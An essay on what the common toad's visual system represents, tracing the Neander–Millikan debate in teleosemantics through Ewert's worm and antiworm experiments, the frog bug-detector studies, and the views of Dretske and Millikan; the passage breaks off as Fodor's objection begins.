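# What a Toad's Visual System Represents: Neander, Millikan and the Attribution of Representations by Competence or Function

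## What it means to say that a toad represents its prey

The common toad, *Bufo bufo*, hunts by sight. It turns toward small moving things and snaps at them. Outdoors, most of these are beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes, but toads also snap at strips of cardboard. Jörg-Peter Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, a summary of research that began in the early 1960s, describes how toads orient to a plain black strip and snap at it as long as it moves along its long axis, as a worm does.

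A toad that snaps at cardboard wastes a snap, but whether it was wrong about anything depends on what the state of its visual system stood for. If the state meant *there is food here*, it was false. But it may have meant only *there is something small and elongated here, moving lengthwise*, in which case the toad was unlucky but not mistaken, since the cardboard fit that description.

Philosophers of mind have argued about this case, and about frogs that behave in much the same way, since the 1980s. Ruth Millikan holds that the toad's visual state represents food, while Karen Neander holds that it represents a configuration of visible features. The case appeals to philosophers because it is simple. People have thoughts about Paris and about next Tuesday, and it is puzzling how a physical state of a brain could be about anything. If biology alone could explain how a toad's neurons represent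 something, without relying on notions such as meaning, there would be some hope of extending the explanation to human thought. The philosopher Frances Egan (2022), in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, describes this hope as standard practice among philosophers who share the aim, though it is a presumption and could be wrong.

### Representation and error

In this debate, a *representation* is an internal state that stands for some condition and can be correct or incorrect about it. Its *content* is what it presents as being the case, which determines when it is correct. For example, a state with the content *there is food here* is correct if food is present and a *misrepresentation* if not.

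Content is distinct from the physical state that has it, which Egan calls the vehicle in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014). In the toad, the usual candidate for the vehicle is the firing of T5(2) cells, midbrain neurons whose activity closely matches the toad's choice of prey. An electrode can record the firing but not its content, so two people who agree about every recording can still disagree about what the firing represents.

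Representation differs from the weaker relation that philosophers call natural meaning, as when smoke means fire, because a representation can be wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, natural meaning cannot be false. If Colleen's spots mean measles, then she has measles. But a thought that she has measles can be false and still be about measles. Fred Dretske, a philosopher whom Egan quotes, says that only a system that can get things wrong has anything approaching meaning when it gets them right.

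The *crude causal theory* of content leaves no room for error. It holds that a state R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F is always what causes R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joan. Cats usually cause her belief that there is a cat nearby, but on one occasion a small fox causes it. The natural description is that Joan has mistaken the fox for a cat and believes something false. But on the crude causal theory, the content of her belief cannot be *cat*, because cats are not its only cause. The content has to be something like *cat or small fox*, which makes her belief true.

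The crude theory rules out any other error in the same way, since anything that causes the state becomes part of what the state is about. Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984, as the "disjunction problem". Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, remarks that nobody accepts the crude theory. It is still useful as a contrast, because it shows that a better theory has to pick out which of a state's causes the state represents.

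On the crude theory, the toad's state would mean *worm or beetle or cardboard strip*, or anything else that ever triggered it, so no toad would ever be wrong. One repair is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, such as decent light and a clear view. This may solve the problem of Joan's fox, but the toad snaps at a black strip even when it is clearly visible against a white background. The encyclopedia's article on causal theories suggests that a person who confuses foxes with dogs even in good conditions perhaps has no representation of dogs, only one of the dog family. By the same reasoning, the toad would have only a representation that covers both worms and strips. This is close to Neander's answer, but it assumes that whatever fools an animal in good light is part of the content of its representation, which someone on Millikan's side would deny.

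Even in good conditions, the firing of the toad's T5(2) cells has several causes. A worm causes an image on the toad's retina, the image causes activity in the optic nerve, and this activity makes the cells fire. This raises the question of why the firing is about the worm and not the image. Garson distinguishes this problem, the problem of *distal content*, from the one that divides Neander and Millikan. Both take the toad's state to represent an object in front of the toad, but they disagree about which property the state represents the object as having.

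### Two meanings of "function"

Functions seem a promising way to pick out the causes that determine content, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories on which content depends on functions, usually functions acquired through selection. But biologists and philosophers use "function" in more than one sense, and the choice between them matters here.

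A *selected function* is an effect that explains why selection favoured things of a given type. Neander gave an influential definition in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) and repeated it in her chapter of *Millikan and Her Critics* (2013). On her definition, the proper function of an item in an organism is to do whatever earlier items of the same type did that both contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genotype that gives rise to the item. Inclusive fitness is, roughly, an organism's success in getting its genes into later generations, whether through its own offspring or its relatives'.

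Hearts pump blood and make a whooshing noise. Ancestral hearts did both, but only the pumping kept the ancestors alive and so helps to explain why there are hearts today. Pumping is therefore the heart's function. A heart too diseased to pump still has that function, because earlier hearts pumped, and so it is failing at something. Teleosemanticists use "failing" as a plain description of how the item relates to its history, with no blame implied.

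A *causal-role function* is what a part currently contributes to some capacity of the whole system, whatever the part's history. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins, whose definition Amundson and Lauder (1994) set out in *Function Without Purpose*. A part has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis of some capacity of the system, if the part can do F in that system and the analysis adequately explains the capacity partly by citing the part's ability to do F. The heart's function is again to pump relative to an analysis of circulation, but it is to make a noise relative to an analysis of how a body reveals its condition to a doctor with a stethoscope.

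Critics thought that this made functions too easy to attribute. Cummins replied that some analyses are much more valuable than others. A good one explains a complicated capacity through parts whose own capacities are simpler and different in kind, and it reveals a good deal of organisation among those parts. Where there is little organisation, there is little reason to talk of functions. Amundson, a philosopher, and Lauder, a biologist, add that anatomists routinely use causal-role functions and can measure them in the laboratory, whereas establishing after the fact how selection acted on any particular structure is virtually impossible.

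For the toad, this last objection matters most when we ask what its visual system was selected to detect. Nobody seriously doubts that snapping evolved because it got toads fed. But selection could have favoured a detector of food, or a detector of small things moving lengthwise, which were usually food. Both descriptions fit the same history, and more fossils would not help us choose between them.

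Teleosemanticists prefer selected functions because they allow for error. A part has a causal-role function only if it can perform it, so a heart that cannot pump does not have the causal-role function of pumping and cannot fail at it. A main theme of Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) is that accounts of function that leave out history deal badly with items that cannot perform their functions. Some defenders of causal-role functions reply that biology does not need a notion of malfunction, and others treat malfunction as departure from what is statistically typical. A theory of content cannot easily adopt the first reply, because the toad's state can misrepresent only if there is some standard it can fall short of.

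### Whether it represents, and what

The question of what makes a state a representation is easily confused with the question of what gives a representation its particular content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers on teleosemantics have tended to concentrate on content. Neander and Millikan disagree about content, but both accept that the toad's visual state represents something.

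A theory can explain what a representation is about without explaining what makes something a representation. Neander's chapter lists several mechanisms whose function is to produce one thing in response to another. The pancreas, for instance, has the function of secreting insulin in response to raised glucose in the blood, but few people would say that insulin represents sugar. So even if the function of responding to something determines what a representation is about, a theory still needs to explain why activity in the toad's midbrain is a representation and insulin in its blood is not. Neander limits her proposal to states of sensory systems, which excludes insulin but does not by itself explain the difference.

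Egan thinks that describing the toad's cells as representing anything is a convenient gloss on their causal role, and she takes the competing descriptions of their content as evidence for this. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, answers that our inability to specify exactly what the cells represent does not show that they represent nothing. That seems logically right, but those who think the cells do represent something still need a positive argument.

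### Three senses of competence

"Competence versus function", with Neander going by what the toad can do and Millikan by what its equipment is for, is too loose a summary of their dispute. "Competence" can mean at least three things, and they lead to different conclusions about the cardboard.

A system's *discriminative capacity* is its ability to tell stimuli apart. A toad readily distinguishes a strip moving lengthwise from the same strip moving broadside on, but not a worm from a strip that looks and moves like one. An experimenter can establish this by presenting stimuli and counting responses, without knowing the toad's ancestry. If discriminative capacity alone determined content, the snap at the cardboard would not be an error, because the strip is the sort of thing the system responds to.

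*Task success* means reliably achieving some result, such as catching food. By this standard the snap is a failure. Success depends on the animal's surroundings as well as its abilities. A toad that cannot recognise food as such will still eat well where most worm-shaped things are edible. It will starve in a laboratory stocked only with cardboard, even though its powers of discrimination have not changed.

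*Computational competence* is the ability to compute a specified mathematical function. "Function" here has a further, unrelated sense and means a rule that pairs inputs with outputs. Egan's example is an adding device. A theorist supplies a mapping from the device's physical states to numbers. If the device goes into the states that map to 57 and 43, and then into the state that maps to 100, it has added correctly. If it goes into the state for 99 instead, it has made a mistake. If damage puts it into a state that maps to no number, it has simply malfunctioned. The standard of correctness depends only on the rule and the mapping, not on the device's history.

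A computation can also be correct without being useful to the animal. Egan cites David Marr's theory of early vision, in which part of the visual system smooths the pattern of light on the retina and computes how sharply brightness changes across it. That calculation helps an animal find the edges of objects only in a world where sharp changes in brightness tend to fall at edges, but the mechanism would perform the same calculation anywhere. Something similar may be true of the toad. Ewert describes its brain as comparing an object's extent along the direction of movement with its extent across that direction. If that is the computation, a strip with the dimensions of a worm should produce the same result as a worm, and that result is correct whether or not the toad gets a meal.

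### Which function counts

Neander and Millikan both ground content in selected functions, so the distinction between competence and function does not separate their theories. Neander writes in her chapter that defenders of teleosemantics, including herself and Millikan, agree that a thing's function is what it was selected for. A toad with no history of selection would represent nothing on either theory, however well it hunted.

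Millikan and Neander disagree about which selected function determines what the toad's visual state represents. Millikan appeals mainly to the mechanisms that use the state, which have the function of getting food into the toad. Neander appeals to the mechanism that produces the state, and holds that its function includes responding to certain causes.

Selection can favour only what ancestral mechanisms did. The visual systems of ancestral toads responded to shape and movement but were not sensitive to nutritional value. On Neander's view, selection therefore cannot have favoured them for responding to nutritional value, even though responding to shape and movement was beneficial because of nutrition. What ancestral systems could discriminate limits the possible functions of their descendants' visual systems, and the function then determines the content of the representation.

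The ancestors' abilities set the limit, and the present animal may fall short of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on teleological theories mentions that frogs with damage to the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs. Such a frog has lost much of its ability to discriminate, but its visual system still has the function it was selected for, so on Neander's theory the frog misrepresents the hand. A theory based only on the frog's present capacities would have to include hands in the content, and the frog's response would then no longer count as an error, as happened in Joan's case.

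## What experiments on frogs and toads found, 1959 to the 1980s

The experiments philosophers know best on what frogs and toads can tell apart began with frogs. Earlier physiologists had shone small spots of light on the frog's retina and recorded from fibres of the optic nerve, which runs from the eye to the brain. Some fibres fired when a light came on, some when it went off, and some at both moments. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, suspected that these results were true but misleading. If the eye itself picks out patterns that matter to the animal, spots of light may not reveal them. So they showed frogs things that frogs eat, things that frogs flee from, and geometrical figures, and looked for what the stimuli that made the fibres fire had in common.

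### Four kinds of fibre in the frog's optic nerve

The team used the leopard frog, *Rana pipiens*. They opened a small flap of bone behind the eye or over the brain, laid the frog on a cork platform under a moist cloth to keep it still, and recorded from single fibres with a fine metal electrode. A grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, stood in front of the eye. Magnets held small objects to its inner surface, and the experimenters moved the objects with a larger magnet on the outside. They measured the objects in degrees of visual angle, which is how much of the view an object takes up.

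Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups. Each fibre responds only to events in its *receptive field*, a limited area of the view. Contrast detectors have the smallest fields, about 2 degrees across, and fire when a sharp edge enters and keep firing while it stays. Moving-edge detectors, with fields of about 12 degrees, fire only while an edge is moving. Dimming detectors, with fields of about 15 degrees, fire when the light dims. The team found the fourth group, the convexity detectors, the most remarkable.

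A convexity detector fired when a small dark object, 3 degrees across or less, passed through its field, but not at the straight edge of a large dark object. In a detector with a field of about 7 degrees, a dark square 8 degrees on a side produced no response if it entered edge first and a good response if it entered corner first. The experimenters also waved a large colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, and the detector did not respond. It responded strongly when they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

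Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and asked whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting a bug within reach. Later writers usually say "bug detector". The name is a reasonable guess about what the fibres are good for, but the team recorded from frogs that were lying still and did not measure whether the firing rises and falls with a frog's readiness to snap. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the frog's recognition of prey happens in the eye.

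Their own recordings from further along the pathway suggest that much of it happens later. The fibres lie in no particular order in the nerve, but they are ordered where they end, in the *optic tectum*, a structure in the midbrain. There each of the four groups forms its own layer, which is a continuous map of the retina. When the team cut one optic nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months, the fibres grew back to the correct layers and to their old places on the map. The tectum's own cells lie below these layers, and none that the team recorded behaved like any of the four kinds of fibre. Their receptive fields were also much larger, at more than 30 degrees.

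### Ewert's moving strips

Ewert began by treating the toad's brain as a black box and measuring which objects the toad took for prey. According to doc.surf's *vision in toads*, the toad sat in the middle of a small cylindrical glass vessel while a piece of cardboard circled around it. A hunting toad turns toward its prey, follows it, fixes it with both eyes and snaps, then gulps and wipes its mouth. Since the turn comes first, a toad that turns toward the cardboard has already treated it as prey, so the experimenter can count turns.

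Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978) made the fullest comparison of this behaviour with nerve cell activity, in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*. The behavioural results came from 20 toads. Black shapes moved horizontally against a white background, 70 mm from the toad's eye, at 20 degrees per second. Each series began with a 2.5 mm square, which takes up about 2 degrees of the view at that distance. The experimenters then lengthened one side in steps to 5, 10, 20 and 25 mm and kept the other at 2.5 mm. The long side lay along the direction of movement in one series, as in a crawling worm, and across it in the other, which the laboratory called the "antiworm" arrangement.

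The measure of response was the number of turns per minute. If a toad keeps following an object around the vessel, its turning rate *R* and the average size of its turns *T* are related by

*R* × *T* = *c*,

where *c* is the angular speed of the object. At 20 degrees per second the object covers 1,200 degrees in a minute, so a toad that kept up with it in turns of 40 degrees would make 30 turns. A higher rate means that the toad responds sooner, after the object has moved through a smaller angle. The experimenters took the rate as an index of how probable it was that the object counted as prey for the toad.

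Toads turned more often as the strip grew longer along its direction of movement, within limits. As it grew longer across that direction, they turned less and less. Squares of increasing size gave intermediate results. To express the preference as a single number, Ewert and colleagues compared the average response to a strip in the worm arrangement, *W*, with the response to the same strip in the antiworm arrangement, *A*:

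*D* = (*W* − *A*) / (*W* + *A*).

If a toad turned 30 times a minute toward the worm and 10 times toward the antiworm, *D* would be 0.5. *D* would be 1 if the toad responded only to the worm and 0 if it had no preference.

Since the two strips are the same piece of cardboard, the preference cannot depend on area or on shape alone. Nor does it depend on the strip's orientation, since Ewert reports that a horizontal strip works as a worm when it moves horizontally and as an antiworm when it moves vertically. The preference persisted when speed and distance changed, and it made no difference whether the strip moved smoothly or in steps. It was weaker for white strips on a black background. Toads snapped at the front end of a black strip but at the back end of a white one, so they usually missed the white strip.

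doc.surf shows toads taking up defensive postures in front of a horseshoe whip snake, and in front of a dummy snake made from thin tubing, when either presented antiworm features. Large compact objects also make toads avoid them or flee. So changing a moving object's proportions can change whether a toad hunts it, leaves it alone or treats it as a threat.

### From the retina to the tongue

The toad's retina has three classes of movement-sensitive cell whose fibres reach the brain, R2, R3 and R4. They correspond to the frog's convexity, moving-edge and dimming detectors. Their fibres go to the optic tectum, which contains a map of the view as in the frog, and also to the *pretectal thalamus*, a region just in front of it. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, gives a short summary of the wiring:

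1. R2 and R3 cells excite the T5(1) cells of the tectum. These respond more strongly as an object gets longer in the direction of movement.
2. R3 and R4 cells excite the TH3 cells of the pretectal thalamus. These respond more strongly as an object extends further across the direction of movement.
3. T5(1) cells excite the T5(2) cells, and TH3 cells inhibit them.

In effect, this arrangement subtracts the TH3 cells' inhibition from the T5(1) cells' excitation. A long strip that moves lengthwise, like a worm, excites the T5(1) cells strongly and the TH3 cells only weakly, so the T5(2) cells fire strongly. If the same strip moves broadside, excitation is weaker and inhibition stronger, and the T5(2) cells hardly fire. A growing square increases both, which would explain the intermediate results. The axons of the T5(2) cells run to the medulla oblongata, at the base of the brain, and reach the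 groups of motor neurons that control the jaw and tongue.

To find out where in this pathway the toad's preference first appears, Ewert and colleagues recorded from 10 cells of each retinal class, 21 TH3 cells, 20 T5(1) cells and 18 T5(2) cells. For each class, they calculated the correlation between the cells' firing rate and the toads' turning rate as the strip got longer. A correlation of 1 means the curves of the two rates have the same shape, and 0 means they are unrelated.

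| Cell class | Location | Longer along the movement | Longer across the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | retina | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R3 | retina | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R4 | retina | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| TH3 | pretectal thalamus | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5(1) | optic tectum | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5(2) | optic tectum | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Every class scores the same in the column for worms, so that column does not help us choose between them. This is partly because a correlation of this kind compares the shapes of two curves and ignores how steep they are, so a cell whose firing barely changes can still score 0.9. Once a strip is more than about 2 degrees long in its direction of movement, lengthening it further barely changes the retinal cells' firing, but it does change the toad's behaviour.

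The column for antiworms separates the classes better, and only the T5(2) cells score 0.9 in both columns. But the gap between 0.9 and the R2 cells' 0.8 is small for curves with only five points. I would not rely much on it without the values of *D*, which measure the strength of the preference and also favour the T5(2) cells.

In a 1976 review, Grüsser and Grüsser-Cornehls doubted that either retinal or tectal cells carry out the operations needed to recognise prey. They understood Ewert to have found that toads respond best to objects extending 8 degrees across the direction of movement. Ewert and colleagues replied that neither the toads nor the T5(2) cells show such a peak in response, and that Grüsser and Grüsser-Cornehls had mixed up the T5(1) and T5(2) cells.

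They were more cautious about what T5(2) cells do than the phrase "prey detector" suggests. They called a cell *selective* if its preferences corresponded to the toad's, and *specific* if it responded to only one configuration. T5(2) cells were selective, but no cell of any class was specific. On their account, T5(2) firing approximately reflects the probability that an object fits the category of prey. But the experimenters defined that category by what toads turn toward, so an inedible strip can belong to it. So can the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*, which is distasteful to toads. Collier notes that it still makes T5(2) cells fire and sets off prey capture.

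### Recordings from moving toads, and the effects of damage

The 1978 recordings came from paralysed toads and the turning rates from active ones, and the two sets of measurements used different distances and speeds. Ewert describes later experiments that removed this weakness by recording from T5(2) cells while toads moved freely. When a worm-like strip entered a cell's receptive field from the side, the firing rate rose steeply, and the toad turned toward the strip shortly after the peak. When the strip was close in front, the rate rose briskly, the toad snapped, and the cell stopped firing during the snap. The same strip in the antiworm arrangement produced one or two impulses, and the toad sat still.

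A toad judges an object's real size and not merely its visual angle, which is how large the object looks from where the toad is sitting. In paralysed toads, however, the tectal cells had responded to visual angle. In freely moving toads, they responded to real size, while the retinal cells still responded to visual angle. So the toad's estimate of distance must affect the signal somewhere between the retina and the tectal cells.

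When a toad was inattentive and ignored the worm-like strip, its T5(2) cells fired only weakly, though still more for the worm than for the antiworm. Their activity therefore depends on the toad's state as well as on what is in front of it.

If inhibition from the pretectal thalamus keeps T5(2) cells from firing at antiworms, destroying that region should remove their preference for worms. Ewert and coworkers placed one electrode at a T5(2) cell and used another to destroy pretectal tissue on the same side of the brain. Before the damage, the cell hardly responded to the antiworm. Afterwards, it fired a very strong burst in response, and the toad turned toward the antiworm. Toads with this damage treat any moving object as prey and no longer flee from large ones, like the frogs with thalamic damage that try to catch an experimenter's hand.

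The cell and the behaviour changed together, which is much better evidence than a similarity between two curves. But this does not isolate the role of the T5(2) cells, because the pretectal thalamus has several functions. Toads with this damage also misjudge distances and try to catch things whose images move only because the toad itself has moved.

Electrical stimulation has a similar limitation. A weak current in the layer of the tectum that contains T5(2) cells makes a toad turn or snap as if prey were present, and the direction depends on where on the map the current is applied. A current in the pretectal thalamus makes the toad avoid or flee when no threat is present. Both results fit the proposed pathway, but the current excites whatever cells are near the electrode.

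### What experience changes

Newly metamorphosed toads prefer worms to antiworms before they have caught anything. Tadpoles, which eat plants, show no such preference. The preference matures as the toad grows, and training can weaken it.

In the hand-feeding experiments, an experimenter repeatedly offered toads a mealworm by hand, so the toads saw the prey and the large moving hand together. They came to treat large moving objects, including the hand alone, as prey. Ewert reports that inactivating the posterior ventromedial pallium, a part of the forebrain, abolished this learning and restored the original preference. Training therefore seems to have overridden the preference without erasing it.

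Simple repetition, by contrast, eventually makes a toad stop responding to a worm-like dummy. A second dummy of the same size but with different markings may then bring back the full response. This works for only some pairs of dummies, and for some of those in only one order. Where it does work, the toad must be able to tell the two apart, even though it would have hunted either of them at first. So if a toad responds equally to two objects in the turning experiments, it may be unable to distinguish them, or the difference may not matter to it at that moment.

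### How much T5(2) cells do alone

Ewert thinks that prey recognition in toads probably involves a small population of T5(2) cells rather than a single cell. Each cell has a receptive field about 25 degrees wide, which is far too coarse for aiming the tongue, but several cells with overlapping fields could locate an object much more accurately.

He also thinks other types of cell contribute. Some tectal cells respond to things that approach, others to things close in front of both eyes, and others to movement almost anywhere in view. Several of these types also send axons to the motor regions. He proposes that one combination of active cells produces a turn and another a snap, and that T5(2) cells make these responses selective for prey.

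In the 1990s, some salamander researchers went further and argued that information from each class of retinal cell stays largely in its own channel through the tectum and comes together only in the medulla. Recordings from toads count against this view for toads, since T5(2) cells combine information about size, shape and movement before the medulla. But findings from other animals limit how far the toad's circuit generalises. Researchers have not identified T5(2) cells in the fire salamander, which still hunts, possibly using its T5(1) cells. In zebrafish larvae, a small pretectal area responds specifically to the best prey stimulus, and destroying it greatly reduces hunting, whereas pretectal damage in toads releases hunting.

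Given these findings, T5(2) cells are still a plausible candidate for the vehicle of a toad's representation of prey, whose content Neander and her critics dispute. But "the T5(2) cell fires" is shorthand for activity across a population of cells, in a circuit that also depends on attention, season and experience.

### Why "small, dark, moving thing" fits frogs better than toads

Philosophers often treat the findings on frogs and toads as interchangeable. *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science* lists "small dark moving thing" among the proposed contents for the frog and describes prey capture in toads as very similar. Mendelovici and Bourget (2019), in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, use nearly the same words for the toad.

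The phrase suits the frog fairly well. Lettvin and colleagues report that a frog chooses its food only by size and movement, and will starve among motionless insects. The frog's convexity detectors barely respond to objects lighter than the background, unless these cast a slight shadow at the edge. Even for the frog, "moving" needs qualification, because a convexity detector keeps firing after a small object enters its field and stops. A tenth of a second of darkness then stops the firing.

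Each adjective in the phrase is inexact or incomplete for the common toad. A strip 20 mm long attracts it more than a 2.5 mm square, provided that the strip moves lengthwise, so toads do not always prefer the smaller object. Toads also hunt white strips on black backgrounds, and their R2 cells, the counterparts of the frog's convexity detectors, fire most for white on black. Movement is necessary in the strip experiments, but a worm differs from an antiworm in how its long axis lies relative to its direction of movement, which the phrase omits.

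The difference between the frog and toad findings is partly one of degree. Ewert found the preference for worm-like shapes in all the land-dwelling frogs and toads that he and his coworkers tested. It was clearest in the common toad and least clear in the water frog *Rana esculenta*. The famous frog recordings are also of fibres from the eye, whereas the toad recordings that best match behaviour are of cells in the midbrain.

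## Dretske, Millikan and Fodor on the frog, 1981 to 1991

The philosophers who discussed the frog in the 1980s needed only a little of its physiology, and Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, jokes that their frog is a fairy tale animal. It snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which in its pond is usually an insect, and a signal in its brain connects the eye to the tongue. It also snaps at a pellet flicked past it, much as a toad snaps at cardboard, and several of these philosophers wanted a theory on which the signal is false when this happens.

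Such a theory has to do more than say what makes a signal true. Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, points out that a description of how true representations relate to the world leaves out two kinds of thing, "those that are not true and those that are not representations". When a frog snaps at a pellet, neither the frog's signal nor its heartbeat corresponds to any food, and the theory has to explain why only the signal is false.

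### Dretske's magnetic bacteria

Dretske began by analysing, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), what it takes for one event to carry information about another, a relation he also called *indicating*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's revised version, a state of type R indicates that a condition C obtains if and only if C does obtain and the probability of C, given R, is one. The probability has to be one only while certain background conditions hold, which Dretske called channel conditions. For example, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is pressing the button, provided the wiring is sound.

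Indication, like natural meaning, cannot be false, so in 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A doorbell has the function of indicating a visitor even when a short circuit rings it and nobody is there.

Dretske saw a difficulty in the case of certain ocean bacteria that need water with little oxygen. They contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line the cell up with the surrounding magnetic field. North of the equator the Earth's field slopes downward toward the north, so a bacterium that swims north along it also swims down, toward sediment with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead the bacteria upward to their deaths.

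Dretske was searching for "nature's way of making a mistake". Whether this is an example depends on what the magnetosomes have the function of indicating. The bacterium's state is false if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but true if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, because the bar magnet has changed that field. The history of selection fits both descriptions. Ancestral magnetosomes indicated the sediment only by indicating the field, so selection for one was also selection for the other. Dretske concluded that his theory, as it stood, did not make this a clear case of error.

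This is the problem of distal content in a very simple organism, and adding another sense would not solve it. If the bacterium could also find the sediment by moving away from light, its state could have the function of indicating *magnetic north or dim light*, and a bar magnet would still not make that state false. The argument simplifies the organism, since real magnetic bacteria also respond to oxygen itself, but it does not depend on this simplification.

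Dretske's solution was to require learning. If an animal can learn any number of new signs of the same thing, its state cannot have the function of indicating a fixed list of signs. Only the distant thing stays the same as the animal learns new signs, so the state represents that thing.

Philosophers disagree about whether this works. Even if it does, it seems to deny definite content to any perceptual system that functions without learning. A likely example is the visual system of a newly metamorphosed toad, which prefers worm-like strips before the toad has caught anything. By 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement and kept it only for the kind of content that can explain behaviour. That left him without an account of how an innate visual system represents anything more distant than the light that reaches it.

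### Millikan's producers and consumers

Millikan asked what must be true for a signal to be useful, rather than what it indicates about its causes, as Dretske had. She set out her theory in a book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and in a much shorter paper, "Biosemantics" (1989).

On Millikan's theory, every representation passes from a *producer*, which makes it, to a *consumer*, which responds to it. These can be separate animals. When a beaver notices danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The first beaver is the producer, the splash is the representation, and the beavers that dive are the consumers. Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as a frog's visual system and the mechanisms that shoot out its tongue.

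In either case, selection or learning must have fitted the two to each other. Millikan describes this as cooperation in *A Bet With Peacocke* (1995), a reply to the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. Roughly, she means that the proper performance of each is a Normal condition for the other to perform its functions. For example, splashing helps beavers only if other beavers dive in response, and diving in response helps them only if splashes have something to do with danger.

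Millikan capitalizes *Normal* to distinguish it from "usual". A Normal explanation describes how ancestral mechanisms performed their function on the occasions that led selection to preserve them, and a Normal condition is one included in such an explanation. Normal conditions may be rare. A nearby egg is a Normal condition for a sperm's tail to perform its function, though most sperm never get near an egg.

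For the same reason, most signals of a given type may be false. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. He imagines that they give the eagle call for clouds and aeroplanes far more often than for eagles. Selection could favour such monkeys, because a false alarm only makes them glance upward, whereas missing an eagle may be fatal. The call would still mean *eagle*, since looking up helped only when there was an eagle.

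To find the content of a beaver's splash, we look at the past occasions on which diving in response to splashes saved beavers, and ask what correspondence between splashes and the world helps to explain why it did. The answer takes the form of a rule:

splash at place *l* and time *t* → danger at place *l* and time *t*.

Beavers that dive often escape from something when this correspondence holds, but they waste energy when it fails. Millikan calls the correspondence a *mapping rule*. The content of a signal is whatever the rule pairs with it.

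The place and time of a splash are part of the signal. Changing either one changes where or when there must be danger for the signal to be true, so even this simple system contains many signals with different contents. Honeybees have a richer system. A bee that has found nectar performs a waggle dance in the hive, and the direction and length of the dance's run vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. The mapping rule for dances therefore pairs each combination of direction and length with nectar at a particular spot.

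A false signal can still lead to success. Bees that follow a mistaken dance may come across nectar on the way, or a strong wind may blow them onto it. Millikan denies that these possibilities affect the content of the dance, even if a few ancestral bees did find nectar by accident. The mapping rule has to be part of a single explanation that covers most past successes, and these accidents differ from case to case.

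### How the frog's signal comes to mean "food"

Applied to the frog, the theory gives a content in five steps:

1. The producer is the frog's visual system, and the consumer is the set of motor mechanisms that aim and shoot out the tongue.
2. The consumer's function is to supply the frog with food, since that is what ancestral mechanisms of this type did that led selection to preserve them.
3. When they performed this function Normally, there was food at the place and time of the signal.
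4. The mapping rule therefore pairs a signal for place *l* at time *t* with frog food at *l* at *t*.
5. So a signal occurring now, for this place, has the content *there is frog food here now*.

In a real frog, it is easy to see how the signal indicates location, because activity at different points on the tectum's map of the visual field can correspond to food in different directions.

The second step needs some defence, because ancestral frogs that caught food also survived and bred, and selection favoured the snapping mechanism for those effects too. If its function were to help the frog survive, the signal might mean only *something good for survival here*. Papineau answers this kind of problem with the idea of a part's *specific function*, which he takes from Neander. A part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have when we analyse the larger system into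 its components. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, and if that blood carries no oxygen, the fault may lie with the lungs. By the same reasoning, a snapping mechanism has performed its specific function once food is inside the frog, whether or not the frog lives to breed.

The third step makes the content distal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia remarks, neither retinal images nor the light reflected from prey can feed a frog. Artiga explains in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that on theories like Millikan's, we take the presence of the signal as given and ask what else accounts for the consumer's success. Without a retinal image the frog would have no signal, and so no meal, but once it has the signal and is about to snap, its success depends on whether there is food where its tongue lands.

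The same reasoning gives Dretske's bacteria a definite content. The mechanism that propels them kept their ancestors alive by getting them to low-oxygen water, so their state represents low-oxygen water. A bacterium that follows a bar magnet toward the surface is in error, even though its magnetosomes have lined up perfectly with the local field.

A frog that snaps at a pellet is also in error, because the mapping rule pairs its signal with food at the pellet's position and no food is there. No pellet helped feed the frog's ancestors, so pellets can cause the signal without becoming part of its content. The frog can make this error even if nothing in it is damaged. Its visual system responds as its ancestors' did, but in conditions where the response does not coincide with food. A toad that snaps at a black strip likewise represents food where there is none, even in good light.

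Millikan's theory requires only that the signal and food coincided often enough for ancestral frogs to benefit, whereas Dretske's theory of indication requires that the signal at some point guaranteed the presence of food. Millikan's weaker requirement is a considerable advantage, because it is hard to say, without already assuming what the signal means, under which background conditions a small moving shape would have guaranteed food.

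### Fodor's objection

Papineau lists a 1984 work by Fodor among the first to develop teleosemantics. But Fodor rejected the approach in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and again in *A Theory of Content* (1990), where he used the frog example to argue against it.

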